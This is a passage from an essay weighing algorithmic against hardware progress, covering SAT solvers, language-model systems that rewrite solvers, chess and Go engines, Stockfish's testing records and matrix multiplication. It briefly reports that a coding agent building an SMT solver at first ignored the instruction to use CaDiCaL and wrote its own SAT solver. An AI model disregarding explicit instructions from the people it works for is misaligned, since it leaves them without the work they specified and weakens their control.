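In the early 1990s the leading exact method was DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses the value of one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. In the dinner problem with Ann's second demand, the solver might guess that Ann comes. Then Cleo and Ben must both come, which the rules forbid. The solver backtracks and leaves Ann out, so Ben must come and Cleo can't.

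Suppose the solver had guessed fifty unrelated variables before it got to Ann. Plain DPLL can run into the same contradiction again under each new combination of those fifty guesses, up to 2⁵⁰ times. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which took over in the late 1990s, traces a contradiction back to its cause and adds a new condition that prevents it, in this case "Ann does not come". That condition permanently rules out half of all combinations. CDCL solvers also skip back over guesses that had nothing to do with the contradiction, keep revising which variable to guess next, and store the conditions in a way that lets them work without checking most of them at any moment.

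None of this improves the worst-case guarantee. Clause learning helps when contradictions have short causes, as they often do in engineering problems, but nobody has a good theory of which problems will be easy.

### The Time Leap Challenge

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, set up a contest between three old solvers on a 2019 server with a 2.6-gigahertz Xeon processor and three modern solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. Most of the 200 problems came from industrial, random and combinatorial collections used in earlier competitions. The researchers also ran every solver on the other machine. The table shows how many problems each solver solved.

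| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The modern solvers on the old machine solved an average of 94 problems, and the old solvers on the modern machine solved an average of 80. The modern solver solved more problems in eight of the nine possible pairings between the teams (Fichte and colleagues report seven, apparently by mistake). But the teams tie at 124 problems each if a team gets credit for every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had been at least as important as hardware, with no clear winner.

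The old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old machine. The new machine alone added 27, and the new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. So roughly half of the improvement came from the interaction between solver and machine. Part of this interaction may come from the test set, whose designers picked mostly problems of medium difficulty. Once a solver and machine together are good enough for that range, they can solve many more problems at once.

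MapleSat19's results suggest that some of the interaction between software and hardware is real. It won the main international contest in 2019 and came first on the modern machine. On the 1999 machine, however, it solved only four more problems than Grasp, a program 23 years older, while Glucose solved 33 more than Grasp. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat19's result, though they suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. The newer machine also helped some programs far more than others, with siege solving 56 more problems on it than on the old one and Grasp only three more.

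All the programs on both teams learn from contradictions, so the contest began after the biggest algorithmic advance. Fichte and colleagues also timed some older designs. Satz, a DPLL solver from 1998, solved 7 problems on the old machine and 9 on the new one. To keep differences in programming style from affecting the comparison, they also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform way, without hardware tricks. On the 1999 machine, Knuth's DPLL program solved 6 problems and his clause-learning program solved 31. On the 2019 machine, they solved 4 and 98. The DPLL program did slightly worse on the faster machine, so small differences in these counts aren't meaningful. If solvers like satz had represented the 1990s, algorithms would have won easily.

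Other design choices bias the comparison in different directions. The old machine couldn't run many calculations at once, so the researchers used only sequential solvers. This left most of the modern machine's processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory unused, which understates the gain from hardware. They also avoided recent problems too large for the old machine. Developers had widely used this set of problems to tune their solvers, which helps the newer programs. The results are for one set of problems and may not hold for others. Because of the time limit, counts of solved problems don't give a speed-up factor.

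Armin Biere, who developed CaDiCaL and another leading solver, Kissat, has made a simpler comparison by running competition winners going back to 1992 on identical modern hardware. On the 2022 competition problems, the Maple solvers from 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237, Kissat's 2020 version solved 276, and a 2021 variant solved 284. The 2023 winner solved 272.

Hanson predicted that serial algorithms would improve more slowly once serial processors had nearly stopped getting faster. The solvers in this comparison are sequential, yet their performance improved sharply after three years without progress, long after processor speeds had stalled. This is only one jump on one set of problems, and solvers from around 2022 may suit problems from 2022. But similar jumps elsewhere would count against the hardware explanation.

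### Language models rewrite the solvers

Like any two-by-two test, the Time Leap Challenge can't show whether anyone working on 1999 machines could have found Glucose. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, give some idea of what searching for a better solver requires. Their system, SATLUTION, uses language models to rewrite entire solvers. It started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In the planning stage of each cycle, a language model reads the code, past results and recorded failures, and proposes changes. In the coding stage, another model edits the program and fixes compilation errors.

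Every new version of the solver has to pass two sets of checks, because a fast solver is useless if its answers are wrong. First it must compile and handle 115 simple formulas without crashing or giving an obviously wrong answer. Then it runs on harder problems with known answers. If it reports a solution, a checker tests whether the solution meets every condition. If it reports that no solution exists, it has to supply a proof, which a separate program verifies. Versions that pass run on all 400 problems from the 2024 competition, on a cluster of 800 processor nodes, and the results inform the next plan.

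After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the system on the 2025 competition problems, which had not been used in the process. Their three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 problems, while the gold and silver medallists solved 334 and 331 on the same computers. (*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists the official counts as 327 and 321 out of 400, on different hardware.) Yu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and if they picked their three best solvers by their 2025 scores, the margin somewhat overstates the solvers' advantage.

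The language models cost $1,938. Testing took about 90,000 processor-hours, worth $9,000 to $13,500 at commercial prices, so it accounted for most of the cost. One processor would have needed about ten years to do this testing. Going by clock speed alone, the Pentium III from the Time Leap Challenge would have needed about 80 years. A group in 1999 would have needed hundreds of machines to search for improvements this way, although some of the improvements might have run well on a single machine.

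Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed, but this is doubtful for the gold medallist. According to *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the gold medallist's developers used three language models to analyse strategies, propose new ones and write the code, mostly for a single function in a version of Kissat. The silver medallist, from Biere's group, is probably a better measure of human work. The best SATLUTION solver beat it by 16 problems.

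People also did much of the work in SATLUTION. They wrote the checks, the testing system and a set of starting rules. In a trial without those rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced a much worse solver. The agents often struggled when left entirely alone, and Yu and colleagues admit that the agents lacked knowledge of SAT "at the idea level". So in later stages people chose the broad strategies and the agents implemented them.

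Most of SATLUTION's changes seem to recombine existing techniques, and none that Yu and colleagues list is as big an idea as clause learning. One of the five original solvers already included a tool for exploiting symmetry. Others already used a bandit method, which tries several strategies and shifts toward whichever has been working best. SATLUTION used bandits to control more parts of the solver, changed how they score strategies and packed the data more tightly in memory. Yu and colleagues couldn't measure what each change contributed, because the changes were intertwined across more than 10,000 lines of code.

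But most human entries are recombinations too. The runners-up to Kissat in 2024 were themselves descended from earlier versions of Kissat, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. It seems fair to say that SATLUTION did the field's ordinary work faster and at low cost. This kind of work helps less when the existing solver is already good. In an earlier project, *AutoSAT*, language models rewrote only a solver's heuristics, and the resulting solvers beat the older MiniSat on 12 of 19 collections of problems but beat Kissat on only 4.

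### The 2026 competition

The organisers responded by creating separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which can't win the regular prizes (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*). These sub-tracks are the obvious place to test SATLUTION independently, since the evidence for it still comes from its developers' own runs.

SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) summarises the regular results, in which far more computing power solved only slightly more problems. The winning sequential solver solved 276 problems with up to 5,000 seconds for each. The winning parallel solver, on 32 cores for up to 1,000 seconds, solved 300 using up to 6.4 times as much processor time as the sequential solver. The same parallel program, on 800 cores for up to 200 seconds, used up to 32 times as much as the sequential solver and solved 301, or 25 more. The comparison is rough because the machines differed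 between tracks, and users of the largest system did get their answers in a fraction of the time.

Both winning programs used a symmetry-breaking tool called Satsuma. Symmetry matters in problems such as proving that 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only 20. A plain clause-learning solver takes exponentially longer to prove this as the number of pigeons grows. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that every proof of the kind such a solver builds is exponentially long, so neither a faster machine nor a better way of choosing guesses can avoid this growth. A solver that detects that the pigeons are interchangeable can add conditions that rule out equivalent arrangements, and the proof becomes short.

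### A solver with no human-written code

SATLUTION started from excellent solvers. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) asked an agent, Claude Code, to build an SMT solver from scratch, without writing any code themselves. SMT extends SAT to formulas whose yes-or-no statements have content, such as x = y, so the solver has to infer, for example, that x = z when x = y and y = z. Janota and Olšák gave the agent a research paper describing a suitable algorithm and later pointed out the agent's mistakes.

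The finished program solved 7,468 benchmark problems. Two mature solvers, z3 and cvc5, solved 7,500 and 7,494. The agent's program finished within a second of the fastest solver on 6,486 problems, compared with 7,491 for z3 and 7,308 for cvc5. However, it covers only one of the many kinds of formula that z3 and cvc5 handle. It also relies on CaDiCaL for the underlying SAT search, so the engine that does the hardest part is human work. (The agent at first ignored the instruction to use CaDiCaL and wrote a rudimentary SAT solver of its own.)

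Its best result came on a family of chain problems. Each link makes xᵢ equal to xᵢ₊₁ by one of two routes, through yᵢ or through zᵢ, and a final condition requires the two ends of the chain to differ. Either route makes the two variables equal, so the contradiction is obvious, but an ordinary solver works through all 2ⁿ combinations of routes. Janota and Olšák diagnosed this difficulty and asked for a remedy. The agent's solution was to work out what follows from each route, keep whatever follows from both, and give the solver those facts in advance. The program then solved the chains instantly. A few lines of reasoning had removed an exponential amount of work that no computer could have done.

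The same agent missed things that a student would notice. Its first version ignored "and", "or" and "not" altogether, and its simplifier didn't treat t = t as always true. It did worst at proofs. For problems without a solution, Janota and Olšák wanted a proof that the Lean checker would accept, and only 285 of about 4,200 attempts succeeded. In the rest, Lean ran out of time or other resources, or couldn't complete a step, but it rejected none as false. The agent had trouble judging which steps were small enough for Lean to fill in by itself.

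### Does worst-case hardness limit every problem-solver?

Some writers have concluded from results like Cook's that no problem-solver, human or machine, can get far ahead of the others. Gwern reconstructs the argument from essays by the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam and the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold. According to this argument, most tasks that call for intelligence are at least as hard as SAT, and nobody can solve such problems except at small sizes. Even the best problem-solver can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and the slight extra gain from solving them changes little in the long run.

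Naam gives a numerical example in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could then design a mind of level √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70 percent of its own level. Gwern answers that this can't be literally right, since the AI could match its own level by copying itself. A more charitable reading is that each further gain requires more resources than the last. Whether progress then stops depends on how fast the available resources grow, which is outside the scope of complexity theory.

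Gwern mainly objects that the theorems concern exact answers to every possible case, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, is as hard as SAT in the worst case. Yet by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible, and they have found exact answers for up to 85,900 cities. Real problems also have structure that a program can exploit, as clause learning does. Small advantages can also be worth a lot. A shipping company whose profits are a few percent of revenue would gain a great deal by cutting the last one or two percent of waste from its routes.

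He also points to constant factors, the gains from better hardware and more careful code that complexity theory leaves out. This reply is weaker than the others for problems like SAT. A thousandfold gain in speed allows problems about 32 times larger if the work grows with the square of a problem's size but, as Naam would expect, only ten more variables if the work doubles with each one.

The solver evidence most weakens the pessimists' step from "hard" to "only slightly better." Knuth's two programs ran on the same 2019 machine and were subject to the same worst case, but one solved 4 problems and the other solved 98. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson making a similar point, that a machine could outdo people by having better imperfect heuristics, without solving every hard problem quickly. This doesn't show that anyone will find another method as good as clause learning,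 and some problems may have no structure to exploit. Cryptographers deliberately look for such problems, and the pessimists' argument may be entirely right about a well-chosen cipher.

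## Chess and Go programs

Faster computers have long made chess programs noticeably stronger, though they do little for brute-force SAT solving. Sutton's essay relies heavily on chess and Go, where the case for computing power looks strongest.

### How a program chooses a move

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree. The current position branches into one position for each legal move, and each of those branches again for each reply. A move by one player is called a ply. Where the program stops looking ahead, an evaluation function scores the position, for example by counting a queen as nine points and a rook as five, then adjusting for the safety of the kings. The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move.

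A game tree grows exponentially with search depth. In a game with 10 possible moves at every turn, looking four plies ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead means evaluating a million (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*).

In the late 1950s, researchers found that once one reply makes a move worse than some alternative, the program can skip all the other replies to it. This method, alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same answer as the full search. With the moves in the best possible order, it examines only 199 of the 10,000 positions. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a full search of eight plies covers over 2 trillion positions, while alpha-beta examines as few as 3 million. The saving grows with depth, which makes alpha-beta a scale-dependent innovation. So even in chess, much of the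 benefit of fast machines has depended on a better algorithm.

### What a doubling of speed is worth

The Elo scale measures players' strength, and only the differences between ratings matter. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 70 points means an expected score of 60 percent, and a lead of 400 means 91 percent.

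Each extra ply multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor, so each doubling of speed adds about the same fraction of a ply to the search depth. If each ply adds about the same strength, each doubling adds about the same number of Elo points. *Elo versus speed*, a discussion on the chess programmers' forum TalkChess, traces the usual estimate of 50 to 70 points per doubling to a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn.

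The gain from doubling a program's thinking time shrinks as programs get stronger, because searching deeper changes their choice of move less often and more games end in draws. According to *Elo points gain from doubling time*, the program Komodo gained about 90 Elo points when its time per move rose from 3 to 6 seconds, but only 70 when its time rose from 30 to 60 seconds.

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) measured the effect over a much wider range. He had Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, play a copy of itself that had half as much time, then kept halving the time, for twelve halvings in all.

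| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 24 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 101 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 225 |

The individual steps were uneven because some matches had only 100 games. Matches between copies of one program also tend to exaggerate differences in strength. But the trend is far too large for either problem to explain. *Doubling of time control* offers a rough guess that doubling the time again would add nothing at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, because the program would draw every game against itself. Better algorithms would face the same limit.

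### How much progress computing power explains

Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and the computing power each one used, then fitted a straight line to rating against the logarithm of computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. In Go, a tenfold increase was associated with a similar gain of 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49 percent of the variation.

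In similar calculations for three practical fields, computing power accounted for 73 to 94 percent of the variation in the accuracy of US temperature forecasts, 85 percent for the oil company BP's success in offshore exploration, and 87 percent for predictions of how proteins fold.

These percentages don't measure how much of the progress faster machines caused. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress since 1951, and computing power also rose throughout the period. Two series that rise for sixty years will correlate closely whatever the reason. If algorithms improved steadily over the same years, the method attributes most of their contribution to computing power.

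Thompson and colleagues checked for this by comparing changes from one data point to the next. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power was still associated with a gain of 209 Elo points. In chess, the figure fell from 242 points to 93, and computing power explained only 3 percent of the variation. Chess programs gained about 38 Elo points a year while their computing power grew by 38 percent a year. That growth accounts for about 34 of the 38 points using the higher figure, but only 13 using the lower one. The check misses any benefit that takes programmers time to exploit, and the chess data are very noisy, so the lower figure isn't reliable either.

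The data also have problems. The chess data measure computing power in positions per second, which programmers can raise by writing faster code for the same machine. The protein result is based on five data points. The oil result is based on one company, after the researchers dropped three other companies whose data were too few or untrustworthy.

Thompson and colleagues cite engineers' experiments as evidence of causation. US forecasters, for instance, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such experiments show that computing power helps a given program, but not how much of the historical progress came from it. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the share of progress they attribute to computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

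### New engines on old machines

Running new programs on old machines avoids this problem. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997. A good home computer from 1999 runs it at about 127,000 positions a second, roughly 1/1,600 of Deep Blue's speed. Home computers running the programs of their day didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, when the machines were much faster. So for about ten years, home computers were fast enough to play at that level but had no program good enough to do it.

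Hippke slowed down a modern machine instead of using an old one, and used published benchmarks to match its speed to that of old processors. He says the match could be off by a factor of a few.

A new program may also be better partly because its designers had bigger machines in mind. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2021) proposed two matches to measure this. The first finds how little computing power a new program needs to equal an old program on its original machine, and the second finds how much an old program needs to equal a new one on a modern machine. Each match gives a ratio of the old program's computing power to the new program's. If the ratio is much larger in the second match, a good part of the progress is adaptation to bigger machines. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of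 the experiment.

Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) tried the second match. He ran Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so he could not measure the gap. He then compared Stockfish versions 3 and 13, released eight years apart. With equal computing power, version 13 was 379 Elo points stronger on an independent rating list, or 631 in Stockfish's own tests. Version 3 gained 189 points with 8 times as much computing power, about the improvement in good home computers over those years. It needed 32 times as much computing power to match version 13. Hippke credits hardware with 30 to 50 percent of the gain in Elo. Measured in doublings of computing power, algorithms contributed five and hardware three, a larger share for algorithms than in any of Grace's six domains. All these games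 lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different split.

His figures also allow a rough answer for the first match. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium, at the usual tournament pace of about three minutes a move. Stockfish 8 reaches a similar rating by searching 17,000 positions, which the same Pentium could do in two or three seconds. Stockfish therefore needs perhaps 60 to 90 times less computing power to play at Rebel's level, a gain of about six doublings. Stockfish runs about 10,000 times faster on the best home computers of 2021 than on that Pentium, a gain of 13 doublings. The ratings come from different lists, so the comparison is approximate, but hardware clearly improved more than programs did at this level of play.

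At modern standards the result is reversed. In the TalkChess discussion *The future of computer chess*, Czub (2025) asked whether today's programs could beat the best ones of the early 1990s on the tiny machines of that time. Another member pointed to a match on a 2020 processor in which a 2020 version of Stockfish beat Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, by a wide margin, even though Fruit had 1,000 times as much time. By that measure, better programming was worth more than a 1,000-fold increase in speed over fifteen years, while the same member estimated that a single processor core became less than ten times faster.

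Both results are possible because an old program gains less and less from extra computing time. It would need an enormous amount of computing power to reach a modern level, so the improvement is attributed to the new program. The relative importance of hardware and programming in chess therefore depends on how strong a player one wants.

### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

Faster machines hardly improved Go programs until programmers found a better approach. After one move by each side, a chess game can have reached 400 positions and a Go game about 130,000. Evaluating positions was an even bigger obstacle. All stones are worth the same, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight that lasts dozens of moves. Programmers in the 1990s wrote elaborate rules for recognising territory and weak groups, but these rules often misjudged positions. Faster machines let the programs search deeper,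 but deeper search with a poor evaluation function mainly finds more positions that the function overrates.

Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006, avoids the need for an evaluation function. The program plays random moves from a position until the game ends, when the rules determine the winner. A position from which Black wins 60 of 100 random games is probably better for Black than one from which Black wins 40. The program also builds a tree of the most relevant positions and uses the results so far to decide which move to try next. A common rule is to pick the move with the highest value of

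w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of random games that began with that move, w is how many of them it won, N is the total number of games, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 games and another 5 of 10. With c = 1, their values are 0.82 and 1.19, so the program tries the second move again because it still knows little about it. This is a bandit method, like the ones in recent SAT solvers.

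More random games make the estimates more accurate, and the tree grows deepest where the choice of move matters most, so extra computation became useful. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used for Go rose sharply in 2008, when MoGo's developers moved the program to supercomputers. That August, running on 800 processor cores, MoGo beat a professional who had given it a nine-stone head start. Computing power became the limit only with the new method, since the older programs would have gained little from a supercomputer.

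A lack of computing power may also have delayed the idea. In 1993, the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program that chose Go moves by playing random games, but it played like a beginner even on a small board. It had no search tree, and computers of the time could play far fewer random games per move than later ones.

### Learning without human games

Playing out a game with random moves gives a crude estimate of how good a position is. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks first trained on human games. It beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue used against Kasparov.

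AlphaGo Zero (2017) did not learn from human games or evaluate positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will win. The tree search uses these estimates to focus on promising moves, so it chooses better moves than the network would alone. The program plays against itself using this search, then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

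After three days and 4.9 million games of this training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. It also needed only four of Google's specialised chips to play, instead of 48. In a two-by-two test of the finished programs, the whole gain would therefore appear to come from programming. But DeepMind had spent about 0.4 seconds on each move of the training games, so at about 200 moves a game, a single machine would have needed about 12 years to play them all.

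A commenter in Christiano's discussion gives the more extreme example of KataGo, an open-source program of the same kind, which reaches a strong amateur level on one ordinary processor core while examining only one position per move. The commenter says older programs can't reach that level even on large clusters, and attributes the difference to the hardware that made it practical to train the network.

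AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton's view of learning, but the programmers of the 1990s would have needed its training method as well as the machines.

### How Stockfish improves

Chess programs also benefited from stored computation. In 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced most of its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor, which produced the largest single gain in playing strength in the program's history. Other stored computation matters much less. *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements, reports that tables of perfect play for every position with up to six pieces add only 2.7 Elo points to Stockfish 15.

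Most of Stockfish's other improvements are tiny. The program is open source, and volunteers propose changes to its code. Fishtest, a network of donated computers, then plays the changed version against the current one. Each side gets 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and if the change passes, the network repeats the test with six times as much time. As results come in, the system compares two hypotheses, for example that the change lowers Stockfish's rating by half an Elo point and that it raises it by one and a half. The test stops when the results clearly favor one of them.

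An improvement of one Elo point raises the expected score from 50 to 50.14 percent, so detecting it takes many thousands of games. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) reproduces figures showing that making Stockfish 1 percent faster is worth 2.1 points in the short test games and 1.4 in the long ones. A speed-up of 0.24 percent has an even chance of passing the short test, as does one of 0.7 percent for the long test. These small gains add up, and in 2025 the Stockfish project reported that version 17.1 was up to 20 points stronger than its predecessor.

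Chess programmers disagree about whether to credit this progress to hardware. One participant in *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?* argued that fast machines made it possible to use methods that had required too much computation before. Another replied that very short games on a new machine resemble normal games on an old one, so testing with such games tunes programs for the hardware of 20 years ago. Hippke's estimate supports the reply, since it has Stockfish examining a few million positions per move in its test games, while a home computer from 1999 could examine about 23 million in three minutes.

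Nobody could have run Stockfish's tests in 1999. A test of 50,000 short games takes a modern processor core two to three weeks, and most proposed changes fail. After individual processors nearly stopped getting faster, the computing power available for these tests could still grow, because the games could be played in parallel on thousands of cores. Stockfish's continued rapid improvement is therefore weaker evidence against Hanson's prediction about serial algorithms than it seems.

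### The returns to testing

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used Stockfish's records to estimate the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They measured effort by the number of Fishtest tests completed per day, and converted Elo gains from 2013 to 2024 into savings in computing power, counting about 99 points as one doubling. By this measure, efficiency grew by 55 percent a year. Hippke's direct comparison of versions 3 and 13 gives almost the same rate, with a 32-fold gain in eight years, or 54 percent a year.

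Their model is

growth rate of efficiency = θ × I^λ / A^β,

where I is research effort, A is the efficiency already achieved and θ is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β shows how much harder progress becomes as the program improves. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. Doubling the number of tests per day would then speed up progress by about 31 percent, while each doubling of efficiency would slow it by about 28 percent at the same level of testing.

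The returns to research, λ/β, are about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below 1, the threshold above which gains that feed back into research could keep accelerating, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value of 1. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in testing gives 2.4, but this shortcut is reliable only when both have long been growing at steady exponential rates.

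The evidence that testing drives progress is statistically significant but weak. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data, it predicted the rest only slightly better than a model that ignored testing. Volunteers may also donate more computing time when progress looks promising, which would make testing seem more effective than it is. The fixed rate of 99 points per doubling may understate recent gains in efficiency, because Hippke's results suggest that each doubling adds fewer points as a program gets stronger.

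For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues got a much higher estimate, 3.5, from far less data. They inferred from the Time Leap Challenge that solvers had doubled in efficiency every two years, as hardware traditionally does, but the contest never measured such a rate.

Stockfish provides much better data, but the number of tests depends on both programmers and computing power, since each test needs a person to think of a change and computers to play the games. The estimate therefore can't show whether Stockfish would improve faster with more programmers or with more donated machines.

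## Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Programs for graphics, weather forecasting and AI spend much of their time multiplying matrices, so a faster method would be very useful. Matrix multiplication, unlike Stockfish's records, lets us distinguish gains people missed for lack of effort, gains they missed for lack of knowledge, and (if a recent proof is right) gains that are mathematically impossible.

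To find the entry in row 2 and column 5 of the product of two matrices, one multiplies each number in row 2 of the first matrix by the corresponding number in column 5 of the second and adds the results. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, each entry takes n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications.

### From seven hours to less than a second

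In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues wrote the ordinary method for multiplying matrices in a few lines of Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run. The program took about seven hours to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on a modern computer with 18 processor cores. The researchers then improved the program in six steps on the same machine.

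| Version | Running time in seconds | Speed-up over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 |
| C | 543 | 4.4 |
| Parallel loops | 69.8 | 7.8 |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 3.80 | 18.4 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 1.10 | 3.5 |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.41 | 2.7 |

Python interprets each instruction every time it reaches it, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine instructions beforehand. Parallel loops share the rows among the 18 cores. This made the program 7.8 times faster rather than 18, probably because the cores spent much of their time waiting for numbers from memory. Divide and conquer reduces the waiting by cutting the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory beside each core, so the program uses each number many times before fetching another. Vector instructions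 let a core perform the same operation on several numbers at once.

The last version was about 63,000 times faster than the first, a gain equal to 16 doublings of the machine's speed. It still performed all 69 billion multiplications of the ordinary method and reached only about 40 percent of the machine's top speed.

Part of the 63,000-fold gain comes from features that engineers have added to processors but that a simple program doesn't use. On an old machine with one core and no vector instructions, rewriting the program in C would still have helped enormously, but running loops in parallel would not have helped.

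Leiserson and colleagues blame software's inefficiency on the habit of saving programmers' time rather than computers' time. Saving programmers' time is often sensible, and tuned code is also longer, harder to change and tailored to one kind of machine.

Matrix multiplication is one of the few tasks that specialists tune, because so many programs need it. They put the tuned code in a library, and a Python programmer can use it with one line of code. Most other software has too few users to justify the same work. It would also gain less, since few tasks are regular enough to keep every core and vector unit busy.

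### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The French mathematician Jacques Binet set out the rules for multiplying matrices in 1812, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). For more than 150 years, nobody found a way to do it with fewer multiplications than those rules require. In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight.

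Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The ordinary method computes ae + bg and af + bh for the top row of the product, and ce + dg and cf + dh for the bottom row. Strassen computes these seven products instead:

- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

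The top right entry is p₃ + p₅, since af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh. The bottom left entry is p₂ + p₄, the top left is p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇, and the bottom right is p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆.

For single numbers this is not worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. But the formulas still work when the eight letters stand for matrices. To multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, one can cut each into four 512-by-512 blocks, multiply the blocks with seven products instead of eight, and compute each of those products the same way. After ten rounds only single numbers are left. The ordinary method needs 8¹⁰ (1,073,741,824) multiplications and Strassen's needs 7¹⁰ (282,475,249), according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

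Each doubling of n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.81. The extra additions don't change this exponent, because adding two blocks takes much less work than multiplying them. Mathematicians write ω (omega) for the exponent of matrix multiplication, the lowest exponent that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Strassen showed that ω is at most 2.81. It can't be less than 2, because a program has to produce n² entries.

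Strassen did not need a computer to find his formulas, and the machines of the 1950s could have used them if anyone had known them. The practical gain is modest, though. On the 4,096-by-4,096 matrices that Leiserson and colleagues used, applying Strassen's formulas recursively down to single entries cuts the number of multiplications by a factor of five. The extra additions and memory traffic offset part of that saving, so programmers use the method only on large matrices, if at all.

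### From 2.81 to 2.37

The table shows what lower exponents would be worth for two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices if every method had the same overheads.

| Growth rate | Steps for n = 10,000 | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1 trillion | 17 minutes |
| n^2.81 | 174 billion | 3 minutes |
| n^2.37 | 3 billion | 3 seconds |
| n^2.25 | 1 billion | 1 second |
| n² | 100 million | 0.1 seconds |

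Researchers lowered the exponent from 2.81 to about 2.5 within about twelve years of Strassen's discovery. Dario Bini and colleagues used formulas with a small error that shrinks with a parameter ε, then recovered the exact answer from the results for several values of ε. Arnold Schönhage found that computing several separate products together can take fewer operations than computing them one at a time. Strassen later combined such ideas in what he called the laser method, and in 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd used it to reach 2.376.

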